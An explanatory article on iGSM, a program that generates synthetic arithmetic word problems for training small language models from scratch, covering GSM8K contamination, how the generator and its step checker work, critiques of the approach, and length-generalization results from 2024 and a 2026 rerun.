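# Synthetic grade-school math universes for studying how language models reason

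## Why researchers train small models on invented arithmetic problems

A synthetic grade-school math universe is a computer program that generates any number of arithmetic word problems, each with a correct worked solution. The program builds each problem from a dependency graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities are needed to compute others. Researchers train a small language model from scratch on only the program's output, then study how the model handles problems it wasn't trained on. They can check every line the model writes against the graph and look inside the model for signs of the same graph.

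The best known of these universes is iGSM (the "i" stands for "infinite"), which Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024). It provides an endless supply of problems in the style of GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school math.

### Tokens, layers and written solutions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make that token more probable. This procedure includes no rules of arithmetic, so a model learns to add, or to put its steps in a sensible order, only to the extent that doing so helps it predict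 the next token. To generate text with a trained model, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and the layer then processes each vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. A transformer's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the length of its vectors. Depth limits how much computation can happen in sequence before each new token, so in a 12-layer model, information goes through twelve rounds of processing before the model outputs a token.

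Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous body of text, for most models a large scrape of the public internet. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can use the same learning rule. For example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) fine-tuned models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family on math problems with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore starts with whatever the model learned in pretraining, and outsiders rarely know what the pretraining text contained.

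The last term is the written solution, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Papers also call it a chain of thought or a trace. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model to give the final answer directly, without a written solution, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. This is plausibly because each written step becomes input for the next, so the model gets many passes through its layers instead of the few that a bare answer allows.

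*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models came to write out their reasoning steps. In 2022 researchers prompted large models to produce these steps, first with chain-of-thought prompting and soon with only an instruction to think step by step. Others then trained models on the solutions that reached the right answer. Recent reasoning models go further with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In the prominent published recipes, the reward depends on the final answer and its format, and the steps in between go unchecked. This leaves open whether those steps are sound, and ordinary text gives no mechanical way to find out.

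### GSM8K and its leaks

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K because the largest models of 2021 still failed at multi-step arithmetic. It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, with solutions in plain English that take two to eight steps. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Roughly 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing, though *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) reports 7,473 and 1,319 in the released files. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver multiplies 4 by 2 to get eight dozen, multiplies by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get six each.

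Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the human-written problems contain serious errors, and one of the three samples in their first figure seems to be among them. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That totals 22, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds an extra 3, gets 25 and gives the answer as 11.

Scores on GSM8K then rose much faster than expected. In what they called a naive extrapolation, Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of the problems, more than fifty thousand times the size of their largest model. By 2024, Ye and colleagues described the best scores as near-perfect. Models may have learned to reason, or the test problems may have leaked into their training data.

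Contamination occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training text, so a high score partly measures memory. Ye and colleagues give contamination as their first reason for not studying models trained on internet text. Nobody outside the labs that train these models knows how many math problems the pretraining text contains or what they look like. Even if the exact test problem is missing, the model may have been trained on the same problem with different numbers, in which case a correct answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned or recalled a solution.

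As evidence, these researchers cite *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on GSM1k, a set of new problems commissioned to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's own text (Spearman's r² = 0.36, so one ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in the other). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as partial memorisation in some models, which seems about right, though even the models with the largest drop kept most of their accuracy.

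Later results are also mixed. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often models make logical errors on GSM8K's original questions and on lightly altered ones. On the altered questions, Gemma 2 2B did 6 points worse and Mistral 7B 4 points worse, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B changed by about 1 point, and Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did 2 points better. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) applied a contamination score called CoDeC to four small open models. It flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model, and fewer than 10% of iGSM samples. For every model, it flagged 0.0% of a GSM8K variant with redefined arithmetic operators. This last result is the strongest evidence that some of GSM8K's text is in the pretraining data, because the variant is meant to differ from the original only in its memorisable text. It doesn't measure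 how many points the leak adds to models' scores.

Ye and colleagues ask where a model's skills come from. An unknown amount of leakage of test problems into training data is enough to make the answer unreliable, so the exact amount matters little to them.

Their second reason is that GSM8K has too few solution templates. A template is a worked solution with the numbers and names removed; for Beth's cookies it is multiply, multiply, divide. A training set of 7,500 problems can contain at most 7,500 templates, far too few to train a model from random weights. To get more problems, *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write them in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as Python code. Fine-tuning on these problems raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's score on the real GSM8K test from 44.6% to 68.2%. Ye and colleagues suspect, though they offer no measurement, that machine-written problems may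 keep repeating a small number of templates. This second reason is the weaker of the two, but a program that can draw new templates at random avoids the problem.

### Full control of the training text

Researchers can instead generate the entire training set themselves. For iGSM, a program samples a random dependency graph, turns it into English sentences in shuffled order, adds a question and writes out the solution. Ye and colleagues estimate that their harder setting has at least 90 trillion solution templates. Their model has roughly 100 million weights, too few to store each template separately.

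Ye and colleagues train a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design, in its smallest standard size, with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, and about 124 million weights. Their one change is to use rotary position encoding. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs some way of marking positions. The original GPT-2 uses a separate learned vector for each absolute position in the text. Rotary position encoding instead rotates the vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Ye and colleagues also tried the newer Llama design at the same size and saw no benefit.

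The generator makes new problems during training instead of drawing on a fixed file. For the easier of the two difficulty settings, the model trains for 100,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about 51 million sequences, which typically contain several problems each. Ye and colleagues compute a number, called a hash, from each solution template and divide it by 23. Templates with a remainder below 17 are used for training and the rest for testing. No test problem therefore shares its template or its text with a training problem, which no one can guarantee for a model trained on text from the internet.

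A second advantage is that researchers can check every intermediate step. Cobbe and colleagues had to label sampled solutions as right or wrong by the final answer alone, and acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. With iGSM, a short program can check a solution line by line, testing whether each quantity's inputs were already available, whether they were the correct inputs, and whether the arithmetic is right. Ye and colleagues count a solution as correct only if it passes every check.

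This control makes the problems less realistic. Ye and colleagues leave out everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter, and keep the arithmetic trivial by letting numbers wrap around after 22, like hours on a clock face with 23 marks. They say they do not want to overstate how directly their findings apply to models like GPT-4. Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, rejects the approach entirely because, in his view, the generated problems bear no resemblance to real ones. But he agrees that GSM8K has probably leaked into training data, and he adds that companies keep the strongest models closed, and that those models would in any case be too big to train from scratch in a controlled experiment.

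### What the setting lets researchers ask

Researchers have long disputed whether language models reason or memorise patterns. With a problem generator, they can investigate this by training a model only on problems up to a certain length and then testing it on longer ones, which no stored template can fit. Success on the longer problems would rule out plain lookup, but it would not prove reasoning in every sense of the word.

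Planning is harder to detect. An iGSM problem presents its facts in random order and includes some that the question doesn't need. A model could compute everything it can until it reaches the answer, or it could write only the necessary steps. A model that writes only the necessary steps has presumably worked out which quantities matter before it writes the first line, and its hidden states should contain that information. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers trained on the hidden states of a frozen model.

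Because the checker can locate the first wrong step in any solution, researchers can examine the model's hidden states just before that step to see whether the mistake was already present or the model merely sampled an unlucky token.

OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws suggested that for a given number of weights, it matters little whether a model is deep or wide. But math makes up a tiny fraction of internet text, so an effect specific to reasoning might not show in an average over all that text. Training models of different shapes on only iGSM would expose such an effect if it exists.

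### The programme and those who took it up

Part 2.1 belongs to *Physics of Language Models*, a research programme led by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu. In the abstract for his talk on the programme at the ICML machine-learning conference, he proposes dividing intelligence into separate dimensions, building synthetic training data for each, and looking for laws that hold for all language models, not just one version of GPT or Llama. The series began in May 2023 with Part 1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), on how models learn the nested structure of invented grammars. Part 2 covers reasoning, and Part 3 covers how models store and use facts. Ye and colleagues released Part 2.1 in July 2024 and Part 2.2, on learning from mistakes, a month later. A shortened Part 2.1 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the ICLR conference the next year. With Allen-Zhu's Part 4.1, the programme moved on to comparing model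 designs.

Other groups have since used the setting in their own research. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) mixes iGSM problems into 0.09% of the training text of an ordinary language model, to see whether findings from purely synthetic training transfer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) tests a theory of reinforcement learning on a related task from a different team, also built on dependency graphs. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses iGSM to study how hard fine-tuning examples should be, and *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) uses it to study rotary position encoding.

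In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues made the most direct challenge from within this setting. They trained models of the same size on the same kind of data and asked whether a correct answer means that the steps written before it are valid.

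## How the problems and their worked solutions are generated

The manatee problem, Puduppully and colleagues' running example, is an iGSM problem small enough to solve by hand. Its four sentences, reworded here for clarity, give these facts. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is the last part of the small intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

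The problem never states a number of organs, and the walruses don't affect the answer. A solver has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs, add their counts to get the number of organs in one manatee, and multiply by the number of manatees in a marsh.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Incoming arrows | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i, ilea per manatee | 18 | 18 | 1 (a constant) | 1 |
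| m, manatees per marsh | 3 + i = 3 + 18 | 21 | 2 (a constant, i) | 1 |
| g, salivary glands per manatee | m | 21 | 1 (m) | 1 |
| o, organs per manatee | g + i = 21 + 18 | 16 | 2 (g, i) | 1 |
| z, organs per marsh | m × o = 21 × 16 | 14 | 2 (m, o) | 1 |

The last two values look wrong because iGSM uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The sum 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16, and the product 21 × 16 is 336, which becomes 14.

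Ilea, manatees and glands are stated quantities, because the problem defines each in a sentence. The two organ counts are implied quantities, which follow only from the hierarchy of marsh, animal and organ. Ye and colleagues wanted their data to include three kinds of dependency found in real word problems, and this example has all three: m follows directly from i, o depends on knowing what counts as an organ, and z requires multiplying across two levels of the hierarchy.

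### Counting operations

The measure of difficulty, op, is the number of arithmetic operations in the shortest solution. In the dependency graph, each quantity has an arrow coming in from everything that its calculation uses. A special node called RNG, for random number generator, supplies the constants, and an arrow from it counts like any other. A quantity with t incoming arrows costs

op = max(1, t − 1)

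operations. Combining t numbers two at a time takes t − 1 steps, and the maximum ensures that copying a value or taking over a constant still costs one. The op of a problem is the sum of these costs over the necessary quantities. In the manatee problem, each of the five costs 1, so op is 5. The walrus sentence adds nothing, because the question doesn't need it.

Because op also counts copies, it is a little larger than the number of arithmetic operations. Of the manatee problem's five operations, two are additions, one is a multiplication, and the other two write down 18 and copy 21. A quantity defined as 12 more than the sum of two others has three incoming arrows and counts as two operations.

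### From a random graph to an English problem

The generator draws a target op, which sets the length of the solution, before it generates the problem's content. It then draws a hierarchy of two to four layers with two to four items in each, slightly favoring more layers when the target is high. Every item below the top layer gets a link to a random item in the layer above, and the generator adds more links until the total reaches a randomly drawn number. Each link will become one stated quantity, the number of the lower item in each upper item. The manatee problem has three layers of two items and four links, the minimum for a hierarchy of that shape.

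The generator then names the items, using four lists of nested categories that Ye and colleagues wrote: districts, supermarkets, products and ingredients; zoos, enclosures, animals and bones; schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery; ecosystems, creatures, organs and cells. Each of the sixteen categories has about 100 items. The generator picks one list, takes as many consecutive categories as the hierarchy has layers, and draws names from them. No single problem includes the fact that an ileum is an organ, so a model can learn this only from many problems in which ilea are counted in a total of organs.

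The generator then chooses which quantities the solution will need. It tries implied quantities first, preferring those that span more layers. Adding one also brings in everything it depends on, so the generator accepts it only if the total number of operations stays within a limit. If the limit leaves room for more, it adds randomly chosen stated quantities. In the manatee problem, organs per marsh spans two layers and brings in the other four necessary quantities, so adding it uses all five operations.

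Next, the generator orders these quantities, working backwards from the answer. It starts the list with the quantity that the question will ask for, which it draws from those that nothing else depends on. It then adds quantities to the front, one at a time. A quantity can be added if something already on the list depends on it and nothing off the list does. Once organs per marsh is on the list, the candidates are its two factors, manatees per marsh and organs per manatee. Ilea and glands can't be added yet, because organs per manatee depends on both and isn't on the list.

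Sometimes no remaining quantity qualifies to be placed next. The generator then adds an arrow from one of the remaining quantities to the one it has just placed, which makes the remaining quantity necessary. It also adds such arrows at random when some quantity does qualify. It can add an arrow only to a stated quantity, because the hierarchy fixes the inputs of an implied one. If no quantity qualifies and the one just placed is implied, the attempt fails and the generator draws a new hierarchy.

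At this stage a stated quantity has at most one input, and the total number of operations may be below the target. The generator adds the missing operations one at a time to randomly chosen stated quantities. Each quantity can have at most three operations (four inputs), and the extra inputs are drawn from constants and from quantities earlier in the list. If the generator can't reach the target exactly, it discards the problem and starts again. Ye and colleagues require an exact match so that they can test a model on problems with exactly 23 operations, for example.

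The generator then adds quantities that the question doesn't need. It turns every unused link of the hierarchy into a stated quantity with one to four inputs. These quantities may depend on the necessary ones, but not vice versa. About half of them depend only on constants and other unneeded quantities. Otherwise, the unneeded quantities would tend to come last in any valid order, and a model might learn to ignore them based on their position alone. In the original paper's 21-operation example, 11 of the 26 sentences define unneeded quantities.

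Each stated quantity gets one sentence of the form "The number of [name] equals [expression]." A constant between 0 and 22 can stand alone or come before "more than" or "times", with equal probability. Two other quantities appear as a sum or a difference, and three or more always as a sum. There is no division. The generator shuffles the sentences and adds a question at the end (the question-last format) or the beginning (question-first). Implied quantities get no sentence, and the published version of the paper adds that any implied quantity the problem doesn't mention counts as zero.

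The question is always about the last quantity in the ordered list, so a model in training never gets a question about an intermediate quantity in the necessary chain. This matters later, when researchers keep a problem's text but ask about a different quantity.

### The worked solution and its checker

The generator writes the solution in the order of the list, with one sentence for each quantity. Each sentence names the quantity, assigns it a random letter out of 52 (upper and lower case), and breaks the calculation into steps that combine two numbers at a time. In the manatee problem, the fourth sentence begins "Define Manatee's Organs as m; so m = Q + w", where Q and w are the letters for glands and ilea, and then fills in the numbers. Each operation has one semicolon, so the number of semicolons equals op. Ye and colleagues found that a model was more accurate when the sentence named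 the quantity before the intermediate steps instead of after them.

The steps of the manatee solution can go in only one order, because each quantity depends on the one before it. Larger problems usually allow several valid orders.

The resulting solution is valid, since every step follows from the problem, and minimal, since it computes only what the question needs. Puduppully and colleagues describe a checker that tests each line's inputs and arithmetic, as Ye and colleagues' program does, and also requires the last quantity defined to be the one in the question.

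The checker requires each step to use the right quantities, not just the right values. In the manatee problem, the numbers of manatees and glands are both 21, but a solution that adds manatees to ilea instead of glands to ilea fails, even though it gets the right total, 16. The checker doesn't test whether a step should add or subtract, so a solution can pass every check and still end with the wrong answer.

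### Two difficulty settings

| Setting | op in training | Stated quantities | op in longer tests | Estimated solution templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | up to 15 | up to 20 | 20 to 23 | at least 7 billion (op = 15) |
| Hard | up to 21 | up to 28 | 28 to 32 | at least 90 trillion (op = 21) |

Typical training problems are easier than the upper limits suggest. For each problem, the generator draws two random numbers between 1 and the limit and uses the smaller as the target op. Ye and colleagues chose this method because including more easy problems made training faster. In the medium setting, the average target is about 5.5, and only one draw in 225 gives the full 15 operations. In the hard setting, the average is about 7.5. For testing, a switch in the program sets the target to an exact value, which lets the researchers generate longer problems to test whether a model can go beyond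 its training range.

The hash rule separates training from test problems by their solution templates. To get a template, the researchers replace every number in a solution with 0, rename the letters in order of appearance, and replace the name of each quantity with its type, either stated or implied. The manatee solution becomes a = 0, b = 0 + a, c = b, d = c + a, e = b × d, where the first three quantities are stated and the last two are implied. About three quarters of the templates go into the training set.

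The rule doesn't prevent similar templates from appearing in both the training and test sets, because two solutions that differ only in one plus sign get unrelated hashes. A test solution can therefore share nearly all of its steps with a training solution.

### How diverse are the problems?

Ye and colleagues estimate the number of templates with the birthday paradox. Repeats become likely once a random sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities, so if a large sample has few or no repeats, the number of possibilities must be at least roughly the square of the sample size. This gave the figures of 7 billion and 90 trillion, both far above the number of weights in their model.

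Davis argues that these numbers show the opposite of the diversity claimed for the problems. He calculates that 7 billion templates spread over 15 operations amount to about 3.9 choices per step. The fifteenth root of 7 billion is actually about 4.5 (the hard setting gives 4.6), but this small error doesn't affect his argument. By comparison, he estimates that there are more than 10^50 meaningful 15-word English sentences.

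The two sides are counting different things. Ye and colleagues deliberately leave words, numbers and unneeded sentences out of the 7 billion, because they want to show that a model can't have stored every solution pattern. Comparing that count with the size of the model is the right way to show this, and the number of possible English sentences is irrelevant. Davis is right about the language, though, and anyone who reads "highly diverse" as a statement about word problems in general will be misled.

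The low number of choices per step also means that short problems have few templates, which neither side discusses. The estimates apply to problems at the top of each range, and those are rare in training. If each step offered about 4.5 choices, five-step problems would have fewer than 2,000 templates, and a model of this size could store all of them. This figure is rough, since early steps have fewer options than late ones. The case against memorisation of short problems therefore rests on the held-out templates, because only long problems have too many templates to store.

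### What the generator leaves out

Ye and colleagues removed the need for common sense and large-number arithmetic so that they could attribute a model's failures to its logic. With large numbers, a model could choose the right steps and then get a long multiplication wrong. Arithmetic modulo 23 has only 23 values, so a small model can memorise the whole multiplication table. According to the published version, the conclusions stay the same with a larger modulus such as 2003.

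The wrap-around skews the answers toward 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero and the zeros spread through the calculation. Puduppully and colleagues find that a program that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% if all 23 values were equally likely. Low accuracies on iGSM should therefore be compared with 15%.

Davis objects to nearly all of these choices. His most basic complaint is that the sentences are gibberish. One example from the original paper gives the number of ice creams in each The Fresh Market as 13 more than the difference between a number of supermarkets and the number of grapes in each Parmesan cheese. Correcting the plurals wouldn't help. He adds that every sentence has the same form, whereas GSM8K problems are short stories in which things change. In one, a farmer sells milk, and the reader has to work out that she ends up with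 less milk and more money, and to ignore the fact that she milks her cows twice a day. iGSM problems don't require this kind of judgement. Their unneeded sentences are irrelevant only because of the dependency graph.

He objects that the arithmetic describes no possible world. In the iGSM universe, 7 children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies between them. The numbers also have no consistent order, because adding to a quantity can make it smaller, so no problem can sensibly use "at least" or "more than" as a comparison. With three operations on 23 values, there are only 1,587 possible calculations.

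As a remedy, Davis proposes first giving each quantity a small, plausible value, say between 1 and 50, and then writing relations that fit these values. He thinks it would be easy to build a generator with idiomatic sentences and ordinary arithmetic that never goes above 100. This seems right for stated quantities. If one shelf has 30 books and another has 12, a program can easily write that the first has 18 more. Implied quantities are harder, because a total that multiplies across three or four layers quickly exceeds 100 unless the counts at every layer are tiny.

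He anticipates the reply that he has missed the point, and that the experiments are meant to be idealised like those in physics. He accepts that an idealised study can be useful and cites the first part of the same research series, on invented grammars, as an example. But he asks why this study then uses word problems instead of plain equations modulo 23. He says he wouldn't have written the critique if the paper's title had described it as a study of arithmetic constraints.

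The implied quantities give Ye and colleagues a partial answer to Davis's criticism. To count the organs in a manatee, a model must have learned which of a hundred names are organs, which plain equations wouldn't require. Made-up symbols in made-up classes could have the same effect, so this is a reason for having a hierarchy but only a weak reason for using English. On balance, Davis's criticism is strongest against the phrase "grade-school math" and weakest against the use of iGSM to study how a transformer handles a graph of dependencies.

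### Later generators and different counts

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In *GSM-Infinite*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction between stated and implied quantities but build problems to test existing large models on long texts. They point out that implied steps in iGSM use only addition and multiplication, because the generator always defines the parts before the total. Real problems can also give the total and ask for a part.

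Zhou and colleagues use a reverse mode, in which the generator builds a problem in the usual direction, computes all the values, then hides one of the basic values for the solver to find. In ordinary arithmetic, a reversed manatee problem might give 39 organs and 18 ilea per manatee, with the number of salivary glands left to find, so the solver has to subtract. When totals involve multiplication, the solver has to divide. Reversing a problem can also produce quadratic equations with more than one solution, which the researchers try to make rare.

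GSM-Infinite also uses unneeded quantities to lengthen problems with text that is hard to filter out. Many tests of long-text reading pad a short problem with irrelevant filler, and a search program can find the useful sentences by their wording. GSM-Infinite extends the graph outwards, with most of the extra quantities depending directly on necessary ones, so the extra sentences look like the ones that matter. In the paper's tests, a search program could no longer separate the two. The arrows point the same way as in iGSM, but in iGSM about half of the unneeded quantities are separate from the rest.

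Zhou and colleagues also estimated how many operations GSM8K's test problems need. Most need three or four, and the range is 2 to 12. Only 26 of about 1,300 need exactly eight. Even iGSM's medium setting therefore goes well beyond GSM8K, at least in the number of steps.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, build on GSM-Infinite to train small models from scratch. They use templates to turn the same graph into problems about animals in a zoo, teachers in schools or a film festival, all with the same calculation. They can then train a model mostly on one story and test it on another, which the original iGSM experiments didn't do. In reverse mode, their worked solutions set up an equation with an unknown x and solve it, which Ye and colleagues' solutions never do.

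Their separation of training and test data is weaker. They hash the full text of each problem and solution and remove exact duplicates, so the same calculation with different numbers or another story can appear in both sets. iGSM's template rule is meant to prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues also define op differently, as the number of arrows in the graph. For the manatee problem, this gives 6 if only arrows between quantities count and 8 if the two arrows from constants also count, compared with 5 by the original definition. A sum of four numbers, for example, has four arrows but needs only three additions. An op of 20 in their work therefore represents a different level of difficulty from an op of 20 in Ye and colleagues' work, and the two shouldn't be compared directly.

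Studies that use iGSM itself can also differ in ways that op alone doesn't show. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* gives all problems in a dataset the same op and sets the number of links in the hierarchy to 1.5 times op, rounded down, plus one. A five-operation problem then has eight links, twice as many as the manatee problem, and the problem text lengthens along with the solution. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) instead holds the maximum number of links at 12 while raising op from 2 to 16. Its longest problems spread their operations over fewer stated quantities than the hard setting allows.

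That paper reports the program's max_op setting, which caps the number of operations unless the user also forces an exact value. Under the usual rule, problems capped at 16 would average about six operations, so a dataset labelled 16 may be easier than it looks.

Ecosyste.ms' *GSM8K Generator* page documents a modified copy of the official program, which Ye and colleagues released under Facebook Research's name. The medium setting allows up to 15 operations (max_op) and 20 links (max_edge), though the medium problem printed as a sample has only five operations. The program stores each quantity as four integers, the first of which records whether it is a constant, a stated quantity or an implied one. The documentation says the modified version also generates problems about percentages, time and money in the style of GSM8K, but the sample is about robotics labs and number theory rooms. Its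 arithmetic is modulo 23, so 19 × 14 equals 13.

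## Solving problems longer than any seen in training

Ye and colleagues first tested the models on longer problems. The medium models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with 20 to 23. The hard models were trained on up to 21 operations and tested on 28 to 32. The longest test problems need about 50% more operations than the longest training problems, and about four times as many as a typical training problem.

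Some earlier studies of length generalization started from a transformer pretrained on internet text. Ye and colleagues point out that such a model may already have seen other tasks of the same or greater length and transferred what it learned from them. A model trained from scratch on iGSM has no other task to transfer from.

The test problems have longer solutions than any the model saw in training, but the total text is no longer. In training, the program strings problems together to fill a window of 768 tokens (1,024 in the hard setting). In testing, Ye and colleagues discard any problem that, together with its correct solution, would not fit in this window. The filter is sensible, because otherwise the experiment would also test how the model handles unfamiliar text positions. But it presumably removes the wordiest of the long problems, which may make the test a little easier than one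 would expect from the op.

### The 2024 results

Part 2.2 reports the fullest figures and uses models trained on error-free solutions as its baseline. Each figure is the percentage of 4,096 new problems that the model solved with every step correct.

| Setting | At the training limit | On longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, question-last | 99.1 (op 15) | 92.0 (op 20), 88.4 (21), 84.5 (22), 77.7 (23) |
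| Medium, question-first | 99.3 (op 15) | 92.4 (op 20), 89.9 (21), 84.8 (22), 78.3 (23) |
| Hard, question-last | 99.4 (op 21) | 94.9 (op 28), 93.7 (29), 91.4 (30), 88.4 (31), 84.0 (32) |
| Hard, question-first | 99.4 (op 21) | 94.5 (op 28), 93.3 (29), 91.8 (30), 88.3 (31), 85.3 (32) |

Putting the question first could in principle let a model skip irrelevant sentences as it reads, but the gain is only 0.6 points on problems with 23 operations and 1.3 points on those with 32.

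The hard models are more accurate than the medium ones on problems longer than those seen in training. When the test problems are a third longer than the training limit, the question-last models score 94.9% in the hard setting and 92.0% in the medium one. When the problems are about 50% longer than the limit, the scores are 84.0% and 77.7%. A wider training range seems to increase the length of problem the models can solve more than proportionally, though the hard models also trained on about a third more tokens.

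These figures are favorable because each is the best of four results. Ye and colleagues trained each model twice, from different random seeds, and generated solutions with both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once (here four). They chose the best result separately for every cell of the table, so it's possible that no single trained model achieved all the figures in a row.

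### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Puduppully and colleagues followed the medium recipe, with the same model size, number of training steps and limits on the problems. Their models match the original ones within the training range but do much worse on longer problems.

The comparison is easy to get wrong because the rerun's main tables report only final-answer accuracy. On that measure, the main model (run A) scores 58.0% at 23 operations, about 20 points below the 2024 figure. Under the stricter standard, reported in an appendix, it scores 39.7%, so the real gap is 38 points.

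| Medium setting | op 15 | op 20 | op 21 | op 22 | op 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 models, every step right | 99.1 | 92.0 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 77.7 |
| Run A, every step right | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Run A, answer right | 98.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| Run B (same recipe), answer right | 99.1 | 81.3 | 71.7 | 57.2 | 47.3 |
| Run C (twice the training), every step right | 99.6 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 41.3 |
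| Run C (twice the training), answer right | 99.7 | 87.4 | 80.4 | 68.5 | 58.5 |

Too little training doesn't explain the gap. Run C trained for twice as many steps and gained seven points at 20 operations by the strict standard, but less than two points at 23.

Chance explains some of the gap. Runs A and B used the same recipe but scored more than ten points apart at 23 operations, so Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of that size between models as noise. Reporting the better of two runs, as the 2024 figures do, therefore raises a score. But the better of A and B beats their average by only about five points, and the main figures already come from run A, the better one.

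The 2024 models also seem much steadier. At 23 operations, Part 2.2 reports 77.7% for the question-last model, and an experiment on model shape in Part 2.1 reports 77.9% for a model of the same shape. Puduppully and colleagues quote 76.8% from the published version. If these numbers come from separate training runs, the original setup varied by about a point, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-point gap between runs A and B.

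The decoding method probably matters little. Puduppully and colleagues used only greedy decoding, while the 2024 figures are the better of the greedy and beam search results. But Ye and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 beams on models trained on error-free data and saw no noticeable improvement.

Most of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and Puduppully and colleagues don't account for it. One possible cause is a missing length filter, since their description of the evaluation doesn't mention one. If their test sets include problems that exceed 768 tokens, the models had to work at text positions they never saw in training. They have released their code and models, so this should be easy to check.

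The rerun still supports the basic claim, since Run A wrote a fully correct solution to about 40% of problems eight operations longer than any in its training data. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the 78% from 2024 is better read as the best result so far for this model and data than as a typical one.

### Why long solutions fail when each step is familiar

A rough calculation from the 2024 figures shows that the extra steps in longer solutions account for very little of the decline, even though one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution.

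If each operation succeeds independently with the same probability p, a model solves a problem with n operations correctly with probability p^n. The medium model's 99.1% accuracy at 15 operations implies that p is about 0.9994, or one error in roughly 1,700 operations. If p stayed the same, accuracy at 23 operations would fall only to 98.6%. The actual accuracy is 77.7%, which implies one error in about 90 operations, so each operation is about 18 times as likely to fail. In run A, the error rate rises from one in about 900 operations to one in 25.

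In longer problems, the model probably has more trouble choosing which quantity to define next. The arithmetic can't be the cause, since the model works with the same 23 values at any length. Ye and colleagues report that the most common mistake is to start defining a quantity before its inputs are known. In the manatee problem, the model would make this mistake if it began to define the organs per marsh before working out the organs per manatee. It can't delete what it has written, so the solution fails at that point.

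At each step, the model has to pick a quantity that is ready to compute and that the question needs. To check that a quantity is ready, it has to find each input among the quantities already defined. Late in a 23-operation solution, there are more of these, and they are more spread out, than in any training example. To check that the question needs a quantity, the model has to trace the dependencies back from the question, and longer problems can have longer chains. It doesn't write this tracing down, so it all has to fit into a fixed number of layers, which is one reason deeper models do better on long problems.

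The training data may also have a simpler effect, because no medium training solution contains more than 15 operations. The model never has to choose a sixteenth during training, and it may even have learned to answer by then. The published figures don't distinguish this effect from the difficulty of choosing the next quantity.

### Irrelevant sentences and other limits on the reach

The medium setting's cap of 20 stated quantities also applies to the longer test problems, so problems with longer solutions have room for fewer irrelevant quantities. Puduppully and colleagues found that problems with 15 operations have an average of 2.7 stated quantities that the question doesn't need, while those with 23 operations have 1.4. At 23 operations, 60% of the problems have none. So although longer problems in the standard test require more steps, they are easier in this respect.

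Puduppully and colleagues tested run A without this help, using a widened version of the generator that always builds a hierarchy of four layers with four items each and allows up to 48 stated quantities. They tested 1,024 problems of each kind and scored only the final answers.

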